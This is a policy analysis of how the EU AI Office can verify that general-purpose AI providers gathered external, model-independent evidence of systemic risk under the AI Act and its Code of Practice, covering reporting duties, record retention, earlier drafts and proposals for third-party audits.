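# How the EU AI Office can check whether AI providers really looked for outside evidence of risk

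## The duty to gather external evidence and who it binds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the market, to assess and reduce the large-scale harm their models could do. Some of the evidence for this comes from testing the model. The rest is external evidence, which is not about any particular model and includes published research, specialists' views, records of past incidents and forecasts of where the technology is heading. It is called "model-independent information" in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a July 2025 document that offers companies a way to comply with the Act. Providers have to gather this evidence, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, has to judge whether they did.

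Suppose a provider sends the AI Office a file on a new model and the chance that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Forty pages describe tests, with scores, samples and settings, and one sentence reports that staff carried out a literature review. An official can work through the tests, but she can't tell from that one sentence whether two biologists spent three months on the review or someone spent an afternoon with a search engine. She has to decide whether to believe the sentence and, if she doesn't, which rule the provider has broken.

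### Article 55 and the Code

The legal duty to gather external evidence comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists these providers' obligations beyond the ordinary rules: state-of-the-art model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, serious incident reporting, and adequate cybersecurity. Gathering external evidence is part of risk assessment, though Article 55 does not mention literature reviews or expert panels.

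The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale. The threshold for high-impact capabilities therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved.

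The Code supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted it over nine months. Its chapter on systemic risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), sets out ten commitments and breaks each into numbered measures. Measure 3.1 covers external evidence.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance. But in the first of the Code's stated objectives, Samwald and colleagues write that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm Paul Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, adds that the Code creates no legally binding obligations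 and only helps providers meet the ones they already have.

If both points hold, a thin literature search is not in itself an infringement. To establish an infringement of Article 55, the official with the one-sentence review would have to argue that the provider searched so little that it never properly assessed the risk. This is an inference from the two texts, not a ruling. A provider could also do everything in Measure 3.1 and still assess its risks badly. In practice, though, signatories will deal with the Code before the Act, because the European Commission has promised in its *General FAQ* to focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code.

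### Signatories and everyone else

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

The chapter reaches fewer than those 22 signatories, since it is relevant only to those whose models carry systemic risk, and the Commission's list does not mark which ones do. In a statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the chairs of the drafting groups said they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could take in hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusts it. The AI Office can read what lies behind each literature review if it receives a dozen files,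 but it could hardly do so for hundreds. Many of the newcomers would also be smaller firms with fewer people to do the searching. The Code already allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, in proportion to their capacity.

A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It has to demonstrate compliance by other means, and the European Commission says the documents it submits should include a report on how it intends to comply. William Fry, an Irish law firm, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls proving that alternative measures are adequate "far from simple". How much external evidence a non-signatory must gather is less clear, because Measure 3.1 of the Code does not bind it. But a provider could hardly assess the risk of a large cyber-attack, for example, without looking at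 past cyber-attacks, and officials will probably use the Code to judge the provider's alternative measures. The main difference may be that a non-signatory must first persuade the AI Office that its method is sensible, while a signatory starts from a text that both sides know.

When a provider must have a file ready also depends on when its model went on the market. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

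### What Measure 3.1 contains

The Code's glossary defines model-independent information as data, research and other material that is "not tied to a specific model" and that can help a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk for several models at once. Measure 3.1 opens with a flat obligation: signatories will gather such information relevant to the systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues then give eight methods for doing it:

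- web searches, for example with the techniques of open-source intelligence, which means collecting and analysing publicly available material
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for example of what other models on sale can do
- reviews of training data, for example for signs of poisoning or tampering
- reviews of past incidents and of incident databases
- forecasts of general trends, such as computing power, data availability or the efficiency of algorithms
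- interviews or panels with experts
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, for example on how models affect vulnerable groups

Training data are an odd item on the list because they seem closely tied to a particular model. They fit the definition only where several models share a dataset, or where a finding about poisoned data carries over from one model to another. The list also includes literature reviews, but doesn't specify which databases, dates or languages they should cover, or who should do the reading. The provider with the one-sentence entry appears to have named a method from the list in the Code's own words.

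Signatories do not have to use all eight methods on the list. The measure introduces them with "such as", which the glossary does not define and which in ordinary English introduces examples, and it joins the last two with "and/or". A signatory may therefore use three of the eight, or a ninth of its own. Elsewhere in the chapter the drafters use "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. The Future of Life Institute's plain-language version blurs this distinction because it has providers collecting information "through approaches including comprehensive literature reviews". It also adds the word "comprehensive", which does not appear in the measure.

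The drafters also had a middle option, which they used for post-market monitoring (tracking a model after release). They list eleven example methods and add that the monitoring will "take into account" those examples, so a signatory that ignores them would be expected to explain why. Measure 3.1 lacks even this requirement.

The measure does require a search for each risk. Under Commitment 3, signatories analyse every systemic risk they have identified, and gathering external evidence is one of the five elements of each analysis. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A single general review of writing on AI safety might not cover four such different subjects. Searches can overlap, however, and a recital in the Code spares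 signatories from repeating assessments that are "still appropriate", so a provider may rely on the review it did for its previous model. A short entry in a file therefore doesn't prove that the search was short, since it may refer to a longer earlier one. In that case, the question is whether the earlier findings still hold.

### How much searching is enough

The breadth and depth of the search must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Breadth and depth are undefined, but "appropriate" has a definition that depends on two other terms.

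| Term | Meaning in the Code's glossary |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative still |
| Best practice | What providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best ways to assess and mitigate such risk |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |

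The "suitable and necessary" standard requires a search strong enough to find what matters, but not one that continues long after it has stopped turning up anything new. Both tests depend on the purpose, so the same twenty papers could be enough for one risk and far too few for another.

Best practice is the weak part of this duty because it consists of what providers themselves accept, and the drafters estimated that there are between 5 and 15 of them. Even if every provider did its literature review in an afternoon, that probably wouldn't make an afternoon best practice, since the definition covers the methods that "best" assess risk and not merely the usual ones. But to argue that a search fell below best practice, an official has to know what the other providers do, and a file that records only that a review took place doesn't show this.

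How thorough the search must be is open to argument. The strict view rests on the definition of "appropriate", which names no level below best practice, and on a recital in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The looser view rests on the neighbouring measures, which require "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations (Measure 3.2), risk modelling (3.3) and risk estimation (3.4). Measure 3.1 omits those words and refers instead to "varying degrees of breadth and depth". The omission looks deliberate, so the looser view seems better for minor risks. But a light search for evidence on biological weapons would be hard to call suitable on any reading.

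Model evaluations also have a quality standard that external evidence lacks. The glossary entry on "high scientific and technical rigour" covers only evaluations, and the surrounding entries list what this involves: large enough samples, repeated runs, checks for confounding factors, and enough released material for others to reproduce the result. An official can check a test against those criteria and identify any it fails. To judge a literature review, she would have to borrow a standard from another field and justify that choice.

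### Where the evidence has to go

External evidence is supposed to feed nearly every later step of the risk assessment, and here the Code is firmer. Suppose a provider finds, among reports of past cyber-attacks, a pattern in which criminals used AI models to write convincing phishing messages but failed once they were inside a company's network. (The example is invented.)

That finding should first appear when the provider identifies risks. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory lists the risks that could stem from its model, taking into account external evidence, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and whatever the AI Office or its advisory Scientific Panel has passed on. Measure 3.1 ties the scale of the search to "the systemic risk", yet at this stage the provider is still working out which risks there are. This causes no trouble for the four fixed risks, but the provider has to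 search for new ones before it knows what it is looking for, and a search limited to known risks will tend to confirm the list it began with. Samwald and colleagues accept that the steps may overlap and may need repeating.

Under Measure 3.2, external evidence "will" inform the design of model evaluations, so one would expect the provider in the invented case to test whether its model can help an intruder move through a network, the step at which the criminals failed. Under Measure 3.3, the provider must model the pathways to harm, taking into account at least the information gathered so far. It must do the same when estimating probability and severity under Measure 3.4. If earlier criminals failed because they lacked a skill that the new model has, the estimated probability should go up.

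Under Measure 4.1, the provider then determines whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must again take into account at least what it gathered, and it must leave a safety margin. The margin has to cover uncertainties that include improvements in capability after the assessment and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider can hardly know either from tests of its own model, because it needs forecasts for the first and a record of how earlier assessments turned out for the second. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not go ahead with the model until it is.

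A poor search can therefore lead a provider to run the wrong tests, model the wrong attack and underestimate the risk. An official can also check more than the provider's statement about its literature review, because a real review should have affected the choice of tests or the estimates. But "informed by" and "take into account" only oblige a provider to consider the evidence, so one that read a paper, found it unconvincing and changed nothing has complied. An official looking only at the tests could not tell that provider from one that never read the paper.

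### No fixed checklist

The drafters chose to leave Measure 3.1 open, although they included a presumption of compliance in Measure 8.1, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under that presumption, a signatory that puts certain listed arrangements in place, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having fulfilled the measure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026; GPAI means general-purpose AI) goes further. It interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, as is usual in EU law, and ends with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Measure 3.1 has no such presumption, and the checklist does not cover it.

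The Code probably doesn't prescribe databases and search terms because a list fixed in July 2025 would have aged quickly, whereas a board committee changes little from year to year. Providers could also have worked through such a list without thinking. In the recitals, signatories accept that the pace of AI development makes "purposive interpretation" particularly important, and that they will read the chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues. The chairs urged the AI Office to supplement the Code with such guidance continually. Shared expectations could also form in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the digital policy project CADE, reports that the Taskforce's third meeting discussed how to forecast future risks and whether to pool the companies' estimates into a view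 for the whole industry. Forecasting is one of the eight methods, but these forecasts concerned when models might reach more dangerous levels of capability, which the Code deals with separately.

The official with the one-sentence literature review can best argue from the purpose of the measure, because she can't fault the provider for leaving out lay surveys or market analyses and has no minimum number of papers to apply. She can ask whether the provider's actual search could have turned up something that changed the assessment of a biological weapons risk. To answer that, she needs to know what the provider searched, what it found and what it did with the results.

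## What providers must record and report

An official who receives a one-sentence literature review can look for more detail in the documents signatories send to the AI Office and in the records they keep. Signatories send some documents without being asked, including reports of serious incidents, a Model Report explaining how they assessed and reduced a model's systemic risks, and a Framework describing how they manage such risks in general. They keep many other records that they send only if the AI Office requests them. Commitments 1, 7, 9 and 10 of the Code govern these documents and records, and cover model tests in far more detail than external evidence.

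### The Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time they place a model on the market, and may redact it only where national security law obliges them to. Measure 7.3, which covers the risk assessment, requires every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks. The provider must explain how it ran each evaluation, which tasks it set, how it scored them and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks. It must also describe the resources its evaluation teams had, including time. An appendix treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so an official could ask why a team had only four.

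Measure 7.3 has no matching item for external evidence, so the provider doesn't have to list the databases it searched, the terms it used, the sources it found or the hours staff spent. Measure 7.4 requires any available reports by independent external evaluators and an explanation of why the provider chose those evaluators. But a biologist who sat on an expert panel without testing the model is not an evaluator in this sense, so the provider needn't name her or attach what she wrote. Under the itemised list alone, the provider in the example could have left out its sentence about the literature review.

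Point (1)(a) of Measure 7.3 comes close to filling the gap. It requires the provider to describe its process for identifying risks, and since external evidence feeds that process, the description ought to mention it. But the requirement covers only risks that the provider identifies itself under Measure 2.1, point (1), such as a risk to public mental health. It doesn't cover the four risks that the Code fixes in advance under point (2), which include biological weapons. It makes some sense to leave these out, because nobody needs to explain how they identified a risk that was already on the list. However, a poor search for evidence could do more damage for biological weapons than for mental health. The cross-reference to point (1) makes it hard to argue that the requirement reaches biological weapons because they also belong to the broad types of risk, such as public health and public security,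 from which providers compile their own lists.

External evidence should still appear indirectly in the report. The report must contain the results of the risk modelling, the estimates of each risk with a justification, and details of the safety margin, and the provider has to take external evidence into account in all of these. For example, if it rates a biological attack as unlikely because past attackers lacked laboratory skills, the justification should mention those attackers, and an official can ask where the provider read about them. But she can't tell from an estimate what evidence the provider missed, or what it read and didn't use.

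The Framework may help a little. It has to describe the company's processes only at a high level, but it must also include estimates of when the company's models will reach riskier levels of capability, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. Forecasting therefore probably has the clearest written record of the eight methods for gathering external evidence. If a company commits in its Framework to a literature review for every risk, it must also record any departure from that commitment when it assesses the Framework, at least once every 12 months.

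### "Any information relevant to understanding them"

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe the results of its risk identification and analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them", and then lists eight items after the word "including". That word makes the list a minimum, so a provider can't treat the eight items as the whole duty.

There is a fairly strong case that the general wording on reporting covers external evidence. Gathering this evidence is one of the five elements of risk analysis, so what the provider found is a result of the analysis. One of the Code's stated objectives is also to enable the AI Office to assess compliance, and the Office can hardly do that for Measure 3.1 if the reports leave out external evidence.

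However, the list covers evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates, which are three of the five elements, but not external evidence or monitoring after release. The omission of monitoring is easy to explain, because it has barely begun when the first report is due, but the omission of external evidence is not. A company's lawyer could argue that the drafters went through the elements and left out external evidence on purpose. The lawyer could add that the sentence is about results, while a list of search terms is about method, and that a recital keeps the level of detail proportionate to the risk.

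How much the provider must report probably depends on how much its conclusion relies on the outside evidence. If its estimate of biological weapons risk rests mainly on laboratory tests, with the literature as background, a sentence or two may be enough. If it argues that the risk is low because it "found no published reports" of attackers using AI in this way, readers can't interpret that result without knowing where and how thoroughly it looked. If so, the official can object to her one sentence when the estimate relies on the literature review, and has a weaker complaint when it doesn't.

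The Code's standard of rigour covers only model evaluations, so even a provider that reports its search in full has no standard to follow. For model evaluations, a provider can show that its results are reproducible by securely releasing the evaluation data, code and a description of the method to the AI Office. A literature review could meet a similar test if a second person, using the same queries, databases, cut-off date and rules for excluding papers, found much the same papers. But the Code's standard doesn't require the provider to keep a record of these search details.

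### Records that stay with the provider

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to draw up and keep up to date documents that the AI Office sees only on request. These must describe in detail the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations they conducted, and the safety mitigations. External evidence is again missing, probably because, according to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, Measure 10.1 covers documentation duties that the AI Act already imposes on these providers in one of its annexes. The list was apparently carried over from the Act and not meant to rank kinds of evidence.

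A later paragraph of the measure is more useful to the official because it requires signatories to "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk assessment, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the chapter. The glossary defines a process as a structured set of actions that make up or result in the Code's measures, and a literature search under Measure 3.1 fits this definition. It is less clear whether choosing to read only papers in English counts as a "key decision".

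Signatories must also keep track of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, where they rely on it to show that they follow the Code. A provider that calls its search "appropriate", as Measure 3.1 requires, is relying on one of these, so the official can ask which one and why the provider chose it.

Signatories "need not collect" this information in one medium or place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. On a strict reading, the records must already exist, though they may be scattered across emails, shared documents and meeting notes, and the provider only has to bring them together. On a looser reading, staff may have written nothing down and can produce an account from memory once the request arrives. The words "keep track of" favour the strict reading, since a company that reconstructs its search a year later has not kept track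 of it. But the two kinds of file may be hard to tell apart unless the AI Office asks for the underlying notes with their dates.

A record made afterwards is weaker evidence than one made during the search. Suppose the provider searched in June, released the model in September and received a request the following March. Databases will have added nine months of papers, so running the same query again won't show what the team saw. One of the two biologists may have left. The rejected papers are the hardest to recover because nobody had a reason to remember them. Whoever writes the account also knows what the company concluded, and even an honest person will more easily recall the papers that support that conclusion.

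Samwald and colleagues accept the same point about serious incidents. In a recital, signatories recognise that they can't wait until after an incident to start tracking relevant information, because by then it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The drafters use this to justify setting up records in advance. They don't apply the reasoning to literature searches in any recital, although it fits them just as well.

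A company could save its search results on the day of each search and leave the report until someone asks for it. Exporting the list takes minutes, and most of the work is in writing the report. If a company that assesses four or more risks for several models a year had to write every report in advance, it would produce long accounts of its reading that officials might never open.

### How long the records last

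The Code sets different retention periods for different records, and the ones that matter most here have none.

| Record | How long a signatory must keep it |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the model's architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations (Measure 10.1) | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Information gathered about serious incidents (Measure 9.4) | At least 5 years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later |
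| Processes, key decisions and justifications in the risk assessment (Measure 10.1) | No period stated |

For a model released in October 2026, the provider must keep its description of the evaluations until at least October 2036. The ten-year rule comes directly after the list of four documents and before the paragraph on processes and decisions, so it doesn't seem to apply to that paragraph. The stated purpose of giving the AI Office evidence of adherence on request implies that a provider must keep the records for as long as a request could come. But a provider that deleted its search notes after two years could argue that it was never told how long to keep them.

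The five-year rule covers everything relevant that a signatory gathers under Commitment 9, including from reviews of incident databases for serious incidents involving its own models. It probably doesn't cover notes that staff take when they consult the same databases for background under Measure 3.1. A company that does both at once would do best to keep everything for five years.

### Updates and small firms

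Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Examples include serious incidents and near misses (situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not) that involve the model or a similar one. They also include developments that undermine the validity of the evaluations or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate. A provider will learn of many of these events and developments only from outside, through another company's incident or a new paper.

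The time allowed for an update starts when a signatory becomes aware of the grounds for it, which gives an advantage to a provider that reads little. Regardless of awareness, signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. But they are excused if the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report. So if researchers publish an alarming finding on biological weapons while the model stays the same, the provider has to update its report only if it has noticed the finding and thinks it serious enough to require an update.

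Each update must be based on a full risk assessment, which may reuse earlier work that is still valid, and must include a version number, a date and a changelog giving the reasons for the update. A changelog entry recording that a provider raised its risk estimate after reading a particular paper would give the official the kind of evidence she lacks, written at the time. The first version of a report has no changelog, so it contains no such entries.

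The official may also have to wait for the analysis. Signatories may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the case for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but not the analysis required by Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks after release, she might know that the provider considers the biological weapons risk acceptable but not how it assessed that risk.

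Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may reduce the detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make necessary. Measure 10.1 has no similar exception, so a small company that sends a brief report must still keep track of its searches. The official would therefore learn more from the records the company keeps than from its report.

### What the public can see

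Outsiders see less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the mitigations. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one that has already been through the process.

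Many companies publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. A company may have done a literature review even if its card doesn't mention one, since a summary of results need not describe how the company reached them. The AI Office's copy may not say more, because Measure 7.3 lists so few specific items. Since public cards can leave out the review, researchers in the field, who are best placed to notice a missing paper, will often never see the list of papers the company reviewed.

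### What the earlier drafts required

Three drafts, dated 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, preceded the final Code, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have been released* (2025). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was stricter about external evidence than the final Code. It would have committed signatories to "a thorough process of evidence collection" and set a numerical target for what it called model-independent evidence. For the highest level of risk, a Model Report was to use two forms of this evidence on average.

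The target would not have helped the official much, because it counted kinds of evidence and ignored their quality. A one-line literature review and a one-line search for past incidents would have met it. The draft did set quality targets for evaluations. 75 per cent were to show high validity and, separately, half of those used for the highest level of risk were to have been reproduced. By December 2024, then, there was already an imbalance between tests and external evidence.

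Measure 5.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required providers to give enough detail in a Model Report for the AI Office to assess the methods used, and to explain why the report met that test. A report that said only "Staff carried out a literature review" would plainly have failed. Signatories would also have had to answer requests for clarification with further documents or interviews, and to send the AI Office their periodic assessments of whether their Frameworks were adequate. None of these three duties is in the final version of the chapter, though the Commission can still request information under the AI Act.

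The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the numerical targets and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". The final text does have sharper reporting rules for evaluations and incidents. The December draft had no rule about random samples in its measures on the Model Report, and it required companies to keep incident records for only 12 months, compared with five years now. For external evidence, the final text adds suggested methods, including web searches and expert panels, but no separate reporting rule.

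The December draft hints at why. It names literature reviews as an example of "less resource-intensive methods" that a company might start with before moving on to "more thorough evaluations". If its drafters saw external evidence as a low-effort first step, they had little reason to require detailed records of it. That view suits a quick survey of what is already known much better than it suits forecasts and interviews with weapons specialists, both of which are now on the list.

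The drafters also had a more general reason to be wary of demanding records. The first draft would have required the Model Report to match what a company used internally when deciding whether to release a model. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and would harm internal decision-making, and the drafters removed it. They suggested, for example, that legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all. The same could happen with literature searches if a biologist knew that a regulator might read every query she typed. This worry applies less to a plain list of databases, queries and results, which reveals little about what staff think, than to notes on why the team set a paper aside, the records an official would most like to read.

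## Three views of how closely to check

The official with the one-sentence literature review could press for more or let it go. To see what depends on her choice, suppose that the provider's staff did some reading and rated the chance of the model helping with a biological attack as low, mainly because past attackers had lacked laboratory skills. Eight months before the release, a university team had published a study in which people with no training learned a difficult laboratory technique from written instructions alone. The staff missed it. Had they read it, they would have raised the rating and tested whether the model could write such instructions. (The study is as fictional as the provider.)

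One view is that the AI Office should accept a reasoned written account of the search and ask for the records behind it when it has cause. Another is that someone outside the company should test the search itself by reading the search records, repeating some of the searches and speaking to the experts whom staff consulted. A third is that the check should cover only whether "low" was the right rating, not how the search was done.

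Companies, trade associations and researchers have argued about how closely outsiders should check AI developers. They were mostly discussing model tests, security and company safety policies, so applying their arguments to a literature search requires some inference.

### A written account, with records on request

The Code's rules come close to this view, since signatories may wait to compile much of their record of the search until the AI Office asks for it. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can also expect more trust and non-signatories more requests for information. Neither the Code nor the guidelines explicitly state that a written account is enough, but both suit a supervisor who reads first and investigates further only when there is a reason to.

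Of the companies, Anthropic has made the most supportive case for this approach. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it argued that the industry needs rules that hold companies "accountable for documenting how they identify, assess, and mitigate risks". It also asked for flexibility, because the industry is still working out its methods and "different risks require different methodologies". Under such rules, a company would choose how to search and be held accountable for what it wrote about the search.

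Other supporters of light checking appeal to proportionality. On the day the final Code came out, the technology trade association CCIA Europe published *AI Act* (2025), a statement in which policy manager Boniface de Champris called the Code's safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the final Code simpler than the early drafts, but still objected to its bureaucracy and to checking duties it considered very extensive and vaguely worded. More precise wording would address Bitkom's complaint about vagueness, but would also make the rules more prescriptive, which is what CCIA Europe objected to.

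The Code's recital on proportionality, though, ties the level of detail to the systemic risk, not to the burden on the company. It supports a one-sentence account of the search for evidence when the risk is remote or minor, and a long account when the risk is biological weapons.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. CCIA Europe (2024) warned that the second draft would jeopardise them. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back model development in Europe. The drafts asked for plenty that a competitor would like to see, such as details of a model's architecture and training data. A list of databases and search terms is much less revealing, and under the Code, the AI Act's confidentiality article already applies to what the AI Office receives.

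Some external evidence is sensitive, however. A company's forecasts of computing power could hint at its plans, and a list of the papers its biologists found most alarming would help an attacker. That risk is a good reason to keep the list on the company's premises and let an official read it there, but it doesn't excuse having no list.

A better argument is that the provider knows its own model. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, points to a recital of the AI Act that lets providers choose between internal and external testing. The people who built a model know things about it that no outsider will learn in a few weeks. But external evidence is, by definition, not about their model. A university biologist may well know the literature on laboratory skills better than the provider does, and in the example anyone could have read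 the study. The provider is better placed to judge whether a finding matters for its model, for instance because it knows how well the model writes laboratory instructions. So the official has reason to defer to the provider on relevance, but much less reason to defer on whether it looked widely enough.

Industry also objected to the paperwork. The December 2024 draft would have required companies to report every six months on whether they were following their safety policies and whether those policies were adequate. An earlier industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected that this would divert safety engineers and researchers "towards producing redundant documentation". This paper and the later one should probably count as one source, because they appear in the same entry of the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2025).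 Google made a similar complaint in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which its German subsidiary sent to the finance ministry in February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025).

The drafters partly answered this complaint by dropping the duty to send those periodic assessments to the AI Office. The rest of the complaint deserves some weight, because the biologists who read the papers would also have to write up their reading, and a company has a limited number of biologists. But just logging searches would take them almost no time, whereas explaining every rejected paper could take weeks.

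Closer checks might also drive companies away from the Code, which is voluntary. In EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), ten industry associations asked the drafters to remove mandatory third parties from risk assessments and warned that complex requirements would deter companies from signing. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported. A company that doesn't sign still has to assess its risks under Article 55 and can expect more questions about how it did so. Closer checks on signatories need not drive companies away if the Commission checks non-signatories more closely still.

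The main weakness of this view is that officials have to request the records. In the example, past attackers did lack laboratory skills and the rating follows from that, so nothing in the written account would lead an official to ask for more. Christoph describes the AI Office's choice as either routinely sending information requests to all signatories or waiting until a specific failure or risk appears. If it waits, it will read the records of companies with clumsy accounts, while a poor search behind a well-written account will usually pass.

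### Outsiders who test the search itself

The Code already involves outsiders, but it gives nobody the job of repeating a company's literature search. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, independent external evaluators test the model, and independent reviewers check a company's security if its own expertise is inadequate. Under Measure 8.1, companies also assure their boards that their risk assessment is adequate, with outside help "as appropriate".

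Some researchers want outsiders to check the companies much more closely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The auditors would have access to non-public material, including governance records, and would interview staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that the public can't rely on companies "grading their own homework", and that publishing more wouldn't solve this, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

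In the example, auditors would start from the claim that staff reviewed the literature. They would read the search log and ask the staff separately which databases they used and why they stopped. They could call the experts the company says it consulted. They could also rerun some of the searches with a few extra terms, which would give them a fair chance of finding the study.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence their findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Re-running a company's search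 for published research is somewhat outside the proposal's main subject but suits it well, because auditors can do it without the company's help. Even if the company tidies up its search log, it can't remove papers from a public database.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risk. It proposes compliance reviews, which Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had already committed to commissioning. If a framework promises a literature review for each risk, a hurried one would comply, and the reviewer would only confirm that staff had done it. The reviewer could fault the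 provider for missing a relevant study only in an adequacy review, or if the framework said how staff must search.

How well a review can check a provider's search also depends on who the reviewer is and what they may see. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions. In the lightest, one of the four largest accounting firms reads material such as public documents and organisation charts, from which it would learn nothing about the search. The middle version adds internal reports, staff interviews and a firm that specialises in evaluating models. In the fullest, experts in the relevant field work alongside the accountants once a year, with access to every kind of source, from policy documents to technical systems. Field experts are useful because an accountant might notice from the search log that the search was brief, but it would probably take a biologist to notice which study was missing.

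Homewood and colleagues warn that outsiders who see sensitive systems can misuse what they learn. They cite a count of 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties, and the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. They add that reviews cost money and take management time, and that some of that cost is the same however small the company is. Employees may also censor themselves, and a wrong finding can create a false sense of security. The security risk seems much smaller for a review of a literature search than for a review of a model's code, but self-censorship seems at least as likely.

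Industry groups have opposed compulsory outside assessment more strongly than almost anything else in the safety chapter. External evaluation was the only example CCIA Europe gave of a disproportionate safety measure, and Google said that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. According to *Key Considerations*, few outside experts can assess systemic risks in models, and the standards for judging their work are still immature. That was a strong objection to compulsory model testing, but it is weaker against checking a literature review, because far more people can search the scientific literature on pathogens than can test a frontier model.

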